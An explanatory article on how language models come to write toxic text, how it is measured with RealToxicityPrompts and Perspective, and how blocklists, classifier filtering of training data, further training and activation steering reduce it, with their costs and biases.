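# Steering a language model away from offensive text with a second model

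## Why language models write offensive text and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The model can then produce insults, slurs and hateful remarks, sometimes in response to an inoffensive prompt. One group of remedies uses a second model, trained either to recognise offensive text or to write it. During generation, the second model's scores are used to steer the first model away from offensive text. Two older remedies are lists of forbidden words and the removal of offensive documents from the training data.

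### From scores to words

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model behind much of the research in this field, has about 50,000 tokens to score. A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

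p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

so every token gets some share, however small, and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The new neighbour is a complete" and the vocabulary has only three words: "stranger" with a logit of 2, "mystery" with 1 and "idiot" with 0.5. Softmax gives them probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%. The program draws one word at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next word. A common variant, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable tokens, taking them in order until their combined probability reaches a set total, often 90%. With that total, "idiot" stays in the draw because the other two words reach only 86%.

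Because the model draws each word at random, the same prompt can give different text each time, so one clean reply is little evidence that the next will be clean. One offensive word also tends to lead to more. Once the model has written "idiot", it bases every later prediction on text that includes the insult, and text that contains one insult often contains another.

### Why imitating the web brings insults with it

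During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in real documents, and training adjusts its weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. This objective doesn't take politeness into account. If people often finish a certain phrase with an insult, a model that gave the insult no chance would predict less accurately, and training would raise the insult's probability.

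Most research on offensive text from language models uses the term toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Researchers usually measure it with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how likely a text is to be toxic on a scale from 0 to 1. They generally count a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Perspective API's errors affect nearly every figure that follows.

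The definition is open to dispute. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) point out in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that an expression that is harmless, reclaimed or dialect in one community may offend in another. The definition also relies heavily on tone. A calm, grammatical sentence claiming that some ethnic group is poor because it doesn't value education is harmful in a way that the word "rude" doesn't describe well.

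Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used that measure in *RealToxicityPrompts* to score the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. OpenAI had gathered about 8 million documents by following links posted on Reddit, and 4.3% of them scored 0.5 or more. In an open replica of the corpus, the share was 2.1%. OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums, but at least 40,000 of GPT-2's documents had also been linked on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it banned.

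A language model can learn to write offensive text even if only a few per cent of its training text is offensive. Gehman and colleagues had five models write with no prompt, and each could be expected to produce at least one text that scored above 0.5 for toxicity within 100 short samples. Most could be expected to pass 0.9 within 1,000. CTRL, a model that takes a marker for the kind of text wanted, scored well below the others when its marker was set to Wikipedia. This is consistent with the source of the training text making a difference, but the comparison can't establish the cause because the models also differ in size and design.

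### RealToxicityPrompts

The same paper introduced the benchmark that most later work uses. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 English sentences from the replica corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because offensive sentences are so rare online that a simple random sample would have included too few. They used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt. Roughly 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic and 77,000 are not. The model being tested generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all.

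Two metrics summarize these scores. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. A Perspective score expresses how probable it is that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.9 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but not necessarily more offensive. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

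GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 after non-toxic prompts and 0.88 after toxic ones. GPT-3 scored about the same, at 0.50 and 0.87, despite having 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 117 million or so. GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on books, was the worst of the five models, at 0.60 and 0.90. CTRL in its Wikipedia setting scored lowest, with 0.44 after non-toxic prompts, but its lead was less clear than it had been without a prompt, because a model given half a sentence from the web will continue in the same style.

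At least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, over a third of them, are the openings of sentences that were toxic as a whole, because half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more but only about 22,000 of the prompts do. This makes the benchmark a good stress test but a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would encounter.

### What a toxicity probability of 0.5 means

GPT-2's score of 0.48 means that about half of the prompts led to at least one toxic sample out of 25. The share of all its samples that are toxic is far lower.

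Suppose every prompt carries the same risk p that any one continuation is toxic. All 25 come out clean with probability (1 − p)^25, so

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)^25

Setting this to 0.5 gives p = 1 − 0.5^(1/25), or about 2.7%, so a model scores 0.5 if about one sample in 37 is toxic. The score also depends on the number of samples per prompt. With 100 samples instead of 25, the same model would score 0.94.

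The assumption holds in one case, when there is no prompt, because every sample then comes from the same starting point. GPT-2's unprompted toxicity probability of 0.33 therefore corresponds to 1.6% of single samples being toxic.

Real prompts differ greatly in how likely they are to lead to offensive text. A half-sentence about a council budget may never lead to an insult, but an insult is more likely when the prompt ends with an opening quotation mark or "full of". Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five unmodified models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were already toxic, and those that looked innocent tended to end in one of these two ways.

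A prompt counts once toward the toxicity probability, whether it yields one toxic continuation or ten. For a given share of toxic samples, the toxicity probability is therefore highest when the risk is spread evenly across prompts. GPT-2's 0.48 means that at least 2.6% of its single samples were toxic, and its 0.88 after toxic prompts means at least 8.1%. The true shares could be a good deal higher if some prompts are much riskier than others.

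In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) reran the small GPT-2 with one continuation per prompt, and 4.2% of the continuations scored 0.5 or more. If every prompt carried that same risk, the toxicity probability over 25 samples would be 66%, well above the 48% in the original study. If half the prompts carried no risk and the other half carried 8.4%, it would be 44%, so the risk is probably concentrated in some of the prompts. The comparison is rough because the replication used only a subset of the prompts, and Perspective had changed its underlying model in the meantime.

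### Current models

GPT-2's rates are out of date, because people now mostly use assistants. These models have gone through post-training, which is further training that shapes behaviour, for example on human preferences. Post-training has a large effect on this kind of test. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The pretrained version's rate was 20.33% after non-toxic prompts and 98.75% after toxic ones. The instruction-tuned version's rates were 2.58% and 62.79%.

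It is unclear exactly what those percentages measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as an average score over several outputs, but that can't be right, because the pretrained model's average of 98.75% would then exceed its expected maximum of 0.84. The gap between the two versions is still informative, but the individual percentages are too unclear to interpret.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report figures that are easier to interpret in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*. They gave open-weight assistants 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and reported the share of single responses that scored 0.5 or more. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's text, so that it was neutral, forbade toxic content or demanded it.

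| Model | Neutral instruction | Toxicity forbidden | Toxicity demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.19% | 0.99% | 3.79% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.00% | 1.00% | 19.33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 21.27% | 10.18% | 67.15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 33.33% | 12.10% | 28.58% |

These numbers are not comparable to GPT-2's 0.88, which is the share of prompts with at least one failure in 25 samples. A fairer comparison is with the failure rate for GPT-2's single samples, which is at least 8.1%. Llama's rate is well below that. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, at 21%, may be no better than GPT-2 on such prompts, but its answers were also much longer (the sample prompt asks for about 150 words), so even this comparison is imperfect.

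The last row is a reason not to assume that newer training has solved the problem. Qwen3-4B-Thinking reasons in writing before it answers, and Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers. These were toxic nearly five times as often as the answers of its non-reasoning counterpart. Most of the reasoning models they tested were also more toxic than their non-reasoning counterparts, but two that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, were less toxic. For one of them, the rate fell from 28.34% to 7.73%.

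These are small models that anyone can download. The public evidence for the largest commercial assistants is different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model answered 94.67% of clearly harmful requests harmlessly without a system prompt, and 99.53% with the one used on the company's own site. It refused 0% and 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, respectively. But the test pools 16 policy areas, so its results don't show how often the model produces insults. Without a system prompt, the model scored lower than the previous model, and much of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs.

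OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's older standard safety tests as relatively saturated, meaning that recent models pass nearly all of them. OpenAI now reports results from difficult conversations built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Separate toxicity tests have become uncommon in model reports, judging by those that Kini and colleagues surveyed.

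Researchers still use RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics, and have extended the design to other languages. Dan and colleagues list RTP-LX, with prompts in 28 languages that people rewrote for each culture, and PolygloToxicityPrompts, with 425,000 prompts from web text in 17 languages. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, toxicity tended to be higher in languages with fewer resources, so a low toxicity rate in English is weak evidence of how an assistant behaves in a language such as Amharic.

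### Where a developer can intervene

Developers can intervene at four points between the web pages a model learns from and the insults it writes. The earliest is the training data. Removing offensive documents leaves the model fewer insults to imitate, but someone has to decide which documents are offensive, and a developer who starts from an existing model would have to retrain it.

The next point at which a developer can intervene is the choice of each word. A program can alter the logits before softmax without changing the model's weights. In the example of the neighbour, subtracting 2 from the logit of "idiot" cuts its chance from 14% to about 2%, and nucleus sampling at 0.9 would then drop the word. A blocklist sets the chance of every listed word to zero whatever the context, while a second model can take the rest of the sentence into account. Both methods require control over the generation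 step, which developers don't have when a service returns only finished text.

A developer without that control can still check the finished output, and block it or ask for another if it scores too high for offensiveness. This works with any model, but some of the generated text is thrown away.

The last option is to change the model's weights. Further training can make offensive continuations less probable, so that no second model has to run when the assistant is in use. The second model may still be useful during training, where its scores can serve as the signal for what the model should avoid.

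## Blocking words on a list

A blocklist is a fixed list of words that a developer wants to keep out of a model's writing. Developers use it during generation to prevent the model from producing any word on the list, and before training to discard every collected document that contains a listed word.

### Banning a word during generation

The ban adds one step to the loop that picks each word. After the model computes its logits, the program finds the tokens that would produce a listed word and sets their logits to minus infinity. Because exp(−∞) is 0, softmax then gives those tokens a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the remaining tokens keep the same ratios to one another.

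In the example of the new neighbour, a list containing "idiot" leaves "stranger" with 73% and "mystery" with 27%.

Many words consist of several tokens, which makes it hard to choose the tokens to ban. If the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "nitwit" into "nit" and "wit", a ban on "nit" would also rule out "nitpick". Gehman and colleagues therefore stored each listed word as a sequence of tokens and banned only the token that would complete the sequence. "Wit" then has a probability of zero directly after "nit" and its usual probability anywhere else. The drawback is that the ban takes effect only after the model has written "nit", so the model has to continue from there, perhaps with "nitpick" and perhaps with something that isn't a word.

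Matching exact token sequences makes it easy to miss a variant of a word. GPT-2's tokenizer uses different tokens for a word with a space before it, without one, and with a capital letter, so the program needs a sequence for each form. The match can also be too broad. If the list contains "hell" and the tokenizer splits "hellebore" into "hell" and "ebore", the model can no longer write the flower's name. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word. The documentation of *badwords*, a public word list, warns of it.

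### The effect on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues tested their filter on RealToxicityPrompts. They took the banned words from *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, a list of profanity, slurs and sexual terms published by the stock-image company Shutterstock.

| Measure | Prompts | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability | None | 0.33 | 0.27 |
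| Toxicity probability | Non-toxic | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity probability | Toxic | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | Non-toxic | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | Toxic | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Based on the figures for text generated without a prompt, the filter cut the share of toxic samples from 1.6% to about 1.25%, so nearly four in five toxic samples remained. Further training on non-toxic documents reduced toxicity far more, bringing GPT-2's toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts down to 0.23.

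One likely reason for the small effect is that the ban removes a word without changing the rest of the sentence. If the text so far makes an insult likely, the banned word's probability goes to the other candidate words, some of which are also insults.

Models also learn disguised spellings from the web. In samples that Gehman and colleagues printed from unfiltered models, GPT-3 replaced two letters of a vulgar word with dollar signs, and CTRL wrote the first letter of the same word followed by dashes. The toxicity classifier Perspective scored CTRL's continuation at only 0.084, so that spelling would get past the classifier as well as a simple list.

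### What a list misses and what it blocks by mistake

Take a list with four entries: "idiot", "sex", "queer" and "swastika". The last column shows what happens if a program looks for exact matches.

| Sentence | Kind of text | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| You have the brains of a garden chair. | Insult in ordinary words | No |
| Women like her always cry in meetings. | Stereotype | No |
| Well done, genius, you broke it again. | Sarcasm | No |
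| What an 1d1ot. | Altered spelling | No |
| Record the patient's age and sex. | Medical form | Yes |
| He called me an idiot, so I reported him. | Quotation | Yes |
| Our queer book club meets on Thursdays. | Reclaimed word | Yes |
| The lesson covers the Nazis' use of the swastika. | Teaching | Yes |

A developer can add altered spellings as they turn up. IFTAS, a trust-and-safety organisation, publishes a list of reserved words that repeats some slurs with digits in place of letters. Adding spellings doesn't help with the first three rows, because no usable list can ban "chair", "women" or "genius".

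The best-known collection of hateful text without hateful words is *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built with GPT-3. It has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Roughly half are toxic and half harmless, and 98.2% of all the statements contain no profanity or slurs. One toxic example describes a group as bred for sports and entertainment and good for little else.

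The researchers gathered example sentences about each group, taking the harmless ones from news and blogs and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 a handful at a time to make it write more of the same kind, and added the best results to the examples. For 14,174 of the statements, they also ran a toxicity classifier during generation, giving its score the same weight as GPT-3's probabilities. This pushed toxic text towards a harmless score and harmless text towards a toxic one, so that they could collect statements the classifier misclassifies.

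Each statement is labeled according to the kind of examples GPT-3 saw, so the labels needed checking. Human annotators judged 94.5% of the statements they reviewed that were labeled toxic to be hate speech. In a sample of 792 statements, they thought 90% could have been written by a person.

Even a complete list of slurs and swearwords would miss nearly all of the toxic half of ToxiGen. The dataset can't show how common toxic text without these words is, because its makers set out to avoid them. In the ten earlier datasets that Hartvigsen and colleagues compared, the share of texts without explicit words ranged from 26% to 99%. Much of this variation probably comes from how researchers collected the texts, since searching for slurs mostly finds texts that contain them.

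### From autocomplete to a training corpus

Shutterstock created its list in March 2012 to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. It chose the words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and acknowledged that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures. That test is sensible for a search box, because withholding a suggestion does little harm when users can still type the word themselves.

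In 2019 a team at Google needed text to train a language model called T5. They took one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and wrote a program to remove very short pages, placeholder text and pages that weren't in English. The program also removed every page containing any of the 400 or so English entries on Shutterstock's list. The team called the cleaned text the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, and developers later used it for many other models.

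In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Orr interviewed one of C4's creators about that choice. None of the nine engineers on the team was responsible for the dataset, and none felt able to decide what counts as harmful web content. Google also wouldn't have let them publish their own list. A ready-made public list solved both problems, and the creator called it "the best bad option". The creator also called the filtering "bone-headed" and said the team had half expected it to remove text by and about marginalised people.

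### What the list removed from C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The corpus has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the list, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list therefore removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens.

The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A rule that discards a document for a single listed word will remove long documents more often than short ones. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and listed words occur at random, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of containing one and a 5,000-word article has a 39% chance.

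To find out what the removed documents were about, Dodge and colleagues used a clustering program to sort a random 100,000 of them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

They then looked for 22 kinds of identity mention, such as religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations. For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal:

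PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

This measure is zero when the two are unrelated and rises as they occur together more often than chance would predict. Mentions of sexual orientation had the highest values. The researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several concerned same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the documents they read were sexual or offensive, so the list partly worked here, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing.

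The last test concerned dialect. Dodge and colleagues labeled each document with its most probable dialect, using a statistical model that earlier researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Most probable dialect | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

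These gaps are large, but the exact rates are less certain. The dialect model was trained on tweets, which are written differently from web pages. If swearing makes the model more likely to label a page as African American English, that alone would raise the removal rate for the dialect. The 42% also applies to a very small part of the corpus, since only 0.07% of the documents left in C4 carry the African American English label. Even so, labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of a nearly sevenfold difference. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build training data from web pages.

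*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) later found that the Shutterstock list removes mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The study used a newer crawl, applying the list to sentences that name identifiable people in Common Crawl pages from August 2024. The list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonised countries, it removed 3% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Part of the difference between women and men comes from pornography, since "sex", "porn" and "nude" were among the five most frequent matches. People seem to remove far less than automatic filters do. In an audit reported in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by four training-data filters, including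 this list.

Filtering training data with a blocklist can also make a model less capable. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues trained two small models with the same settings, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus filtered with a blocklist. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model trained on the full corpus got 48.97% right and the other got 46.15%. Their list was not Shutterstock's, and they had edited it to avoid blocking identity words such as "Asian".

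The filter also misses some offensive text. Gehman and colleagues note that toxic documents remained in GPT-2's training data even after OpenAI had screened it for "bad" words.

### Why developers keep using lists

Looking up words on a list takes a tiny fraction of the computation that a neural classifier needs, which matters when a corpus has billions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to remove hazardous biology from training data, uses a list of technical terms only to flag documents that might be a problem. A classifier then determines which of those to remove. Around 92% of the documents passed the first stage without being flagged, and running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

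Anyone can read a list, see which entry blocked a sentence and delete that entry. It is much harder to find out why a classifier blocked a sentence. Much of the criticism of C4 was possible because its blocklist was public and Dodge and colleagues could run the pipeline without it.

A list is easiest to justify for the few words that a product must never print. A classifier or a steering method makes a slur less likely, but even a very unlikely word will occasionally appear across millions of conversations. Banning the word during generation sets its probability to zero. A children's reading app or a bank's help service has little reason to print a racial slur in any context, so wrongly blocking a quotation does little harm. The list should be short, because every ambiguous entry causes the kinds of errors shown in the table of examples.

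That certainty covers only the exact forms the program matches. According to Orr, the Washington Post found "swastika" more than 72,000 times in C4, although the word is on the list. Shutterstock, which invites additions to the list, may have added the word after Google built the corpus, or the matching may have failed. A developer who needs a guarantee should also search the finished output for the listed words.

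IFTAS also describes its own list as a basic early step that can't protect a community by itself. Its suggested uses for word lists include screening new usernames and flagging posts for human reviewers, who can correct false matches.

### Lists in training corpora of 2025 and 2026

Developers still filter training data with word lists, and some still use Shutterstock's. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) includes C4's rule on restricted words and links to the Portuguese version of the list. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on making models less toxic, describes removing examples that contain listed words as a common but brittle step for large corpora.

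Several newer projects no longer remove a document for a single listed word. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, used the German and English versions of Shutterstock's list for ELMOD, a small German model meant to run on phones. To keep documents with an isolated match, they removed a text only if listed words made up more than 0.5% of it. A 5,000-word article could therefore contain 25 listed words and be kept. The developers of the Greek model *Krikri* (2025) likewise removed only documents with several matches from a Greek list.

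Other developers look for the words in a page's web address. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, this step removed about 1% of the documents. *FLUX* (2026), a method for preparing training data, uses three lists of different strictness. A word on the first list counts only if it stands alone between hyphens or dots, a string on the second counts anywhere in the address, and the third requires two matches. Such rules let a developer reject an obvious pornography site without also rejecting the University of Sussex's site, whose address contains "sex". They miss offensive pages whose addresses don't match the lists.

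*Apertus* (2025), which introduced a multilingual model, used a toxicity classifier to choose which documents to remove. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports, those for many of the best-known models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention filtering harmful text from the training data.

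## Removing offensive text from the training data

A toxicity classifier scores a document as a whole, so it can screen training text more accurately than a word list. The developer runs every document through the classifier, discards those that score above a chosen threshold, and trains the language model on the rest.

Perspective's documentation suggests thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. A low threshold removes more offensive text, but also many documents that the classifier rates as only possibly offensive. Perspective's scores are meant as probabilities, so about four in five documents that score 0.2 should be harmless.

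The developer also has to decide what counts as offensive before training starts. Training spreads each document's influence across the model's weights, and researchers have no reliable way to remove that influence afterward or to add what the filter discarded. If the developer later decides that quoted slurs are acceptable, or that politely worded stereotypes are not, the old filter will have removed some documents it should have kept and kept some it should have removed. Fully correcting this means filtering the data and training the model again. Scoring the documents takes much less compute than training. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) needed about five days on 128 of Google's TPU processor cores to train each version of a model that is tiny by current standards.

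### Further training on clean text

A developer can continue pretraining an existing model on non-toxic documents alone. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using about 150,000 web documents, less than 2% of the number in its original training data.

GPT-2's toxicity probability fell from 0.48 to 0.23 after non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.59 after toxic ones. Without a prompt it fell from 0.33 to 0.09, which means the share of toxic samples fell from 1.6% to about 0.4%. The researchers also trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic documents, and its toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts rose to 0.77, so the improvement came from the choice of text rather than the extra training itself.

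If the definition of offensive changes, the developer has to repeat only this last stage. But the model has already learned from the offensive text, and the extra training makes such text less likely without erasing what the model learned. Some evidence suggests that intervening earlier works better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested models on harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics. The models responded most safely when safety-focused text entered pretraining at the start or a fifth of the way through.

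### What filtering did to a larger model

Welbl and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus that Google had already cleaned with a word list, and three more on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, the usual cut-off, so they used thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 instead.

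| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 34.9% |

The mildest filter seems to offer the best trade-off. It achieved more than half of the total reduction after non-toxic prompts and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The strictest filter lowered accuracy by 15 points, leaving the model less accurate than an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, which scored 41.9%.

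Prediction loss gives a fuller picture of the damage. For each token in a real document, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(actual token)

A lower loss means better prediction. On C4 as a whole, the most heavily filtered model had a loss close to that of the 417-million-parameter model, despite having over three times as many parameters. All the versions trained for the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no sign that the smaller datasets caused overfitting. The filtered model's higher loss is therefore more likely to come from the narrower range of its training text than from the smaller amount.

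Much of the extra loss was on text that Perspective rates as toxic. On documents scoring 0.5 or more, the strictest filter raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.52, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 7% to 3%. A developer may welcome that, since the aim was to make such text less likely. The same filter also raised the loss on documents scoring below 0.1, from 2.30 to 2.47, which has no such benefit. The mildest filter raised that loss only to 2.33.

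Even with the strictest filter, the model had a toxicity probability of 0.41 after toxic prompts. This is probably partly because the model continues in the style of the prompt. Classifier error also contributes, since human raters judged most of the text with high toxicity scores from heavily detoxified models to be harmless.

### Text about and by minority groups

Welbl and colleagues also used sentences from Wikipedia to measure how much the filtering raised the loss on text about different groups of people. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. The model trained on filtered data did worse on both, but the loss rose more for the sentences about women.

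The pattern was similar for ethnicity. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for text about European Americans, and the largest increase afterward. The unfiltered model was better at predicting text about Hispanic Americans than text about European Americans, so a weakness it already had can't explain these increases.

Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering raised the loss more on the African American English tweets. Perspective's scores may explain this. The African American English tweets scored 0.36 on average and the others 0.26, with 27.9% of the African American English tweets scoring above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the others. A classifier that gives one dialect slightly higher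 scores will remove more of it, and at a very low threshold even slightly raised scores can lead to removal. Welbl and colleagues warn that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias in Perspective concentrated on higher scores, so it may not help at thresholds like theirs.

The filtered model wrote less toxic text in response to both dialects. With tweets as prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.72 to 0.22 for African American English and from 0.59 to 0.14 for White-aligned English. But filtering damaged its ability to model how people write, which a toxicity score doesn't measure.

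### Avoiding toxicity and recognising it

A model that has seen few insults may also be bad at spotting them, which matters if the developer wants to use the same model to moderate comments. Welbl and colleagues noticed a small effect of this kind when they trained a classifier on their model's internal representations. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the most heavily filtered one.

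Longpre, Yauney and colleagues studied this trade-off more thoroughly in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), as part of a project that trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used Perspective to filter two corpora: a copy of C4 made without its word-list filter, and the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They measured how much toxic text each model wrote and how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning for that task. The table shows the results for the Pile as average changes relative to the unfiltered model.

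| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 97.4% | −9.2% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 90.8% | −18.1% | −1.0% |
| Score above 0.5 | 80.7% | −26.7% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.1% | −31.1% | −2.7% |
| Contains a word on Shutterstock's list | 70.7% | −28.0% | −1.6% |

The two columns are hard to compare, so the trade may be less favourable than it first looks. The unfiltered model averaged 88.6 out of 100 on the four recognition tests, and the most heavily filtered one averaged 86.2, which is about a fifth further from a perfect score. The output column averages three rather different measures. After toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the strictest filter reduced the score only from 88.9 to 78.5.

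The word list did surprisingly well. It matched the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 on recognition and slightly beat it on output, but it discarded 29% of the data, while the classifier discarded 19%.

Longpre and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing from C4 the 8% of data that Perspective rated least toxic. The model got 1.4% better at recognizing toxic text, but its toxic output rose by 15.6%. Its answers to questions on unrelated subjects improved by 1.7% on average, whereas removing everything rated above 0.3 made them 2.7% worse. Having less data to learn from may account for part of that loss, but it can't explain the gain from the reversed filter, which also removed data.

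One reason may be that offensive documents are often good writing in other respects, so a model can learn a great deal from them besides offensive language. In both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores were longer than average, and a separate classifier rated them higher for quality. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining and deal with its toxic output later. This advice applies most strongly to a model that must both recognize toxic text and avoid producing it. A developer who uses a separate classifier can train the classifier on unfiltered text and still filter the language model's training data.

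The thresholds don't transfer well between corpora. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data from Longpre and colleagues' copy of C4, whereas almost no documents in Welbl and colleagues' copy scored that high. The word list explains some of the difference, and the teams may have scored or counted long documents differently. It helps to check how much text a borrowed threshold removes.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

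Most models now go through post-training before anyone uses them, so a developer may care less about how offensive the base model is than about how easily post-training can correct it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether including more toxic text in the training data could make that correction easier.

Researchers trained models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and obscene talk. The 4chan share rose from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so any difference came from the added posts. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points.

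As expected, the base models generally became more toxic as the 4chan share rose. Li and colleagues then detoxified them by shifting their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The method, called inference-time intervention, first trains a simple linear classifier, or probe, for each of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from earlier tokens. Each probe learns to tell toxic from harmless text using only its head's activations, which gives a direction that represents toxicity. During generation, the method shifts the activations of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from toxicity. The researchers tried three strengths of this shift.

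The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is Perspective's score, from 0 to 100, for continuations of 3,000 prompts from each dataset. The last column is the prediction loss on ordinary web text.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
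| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

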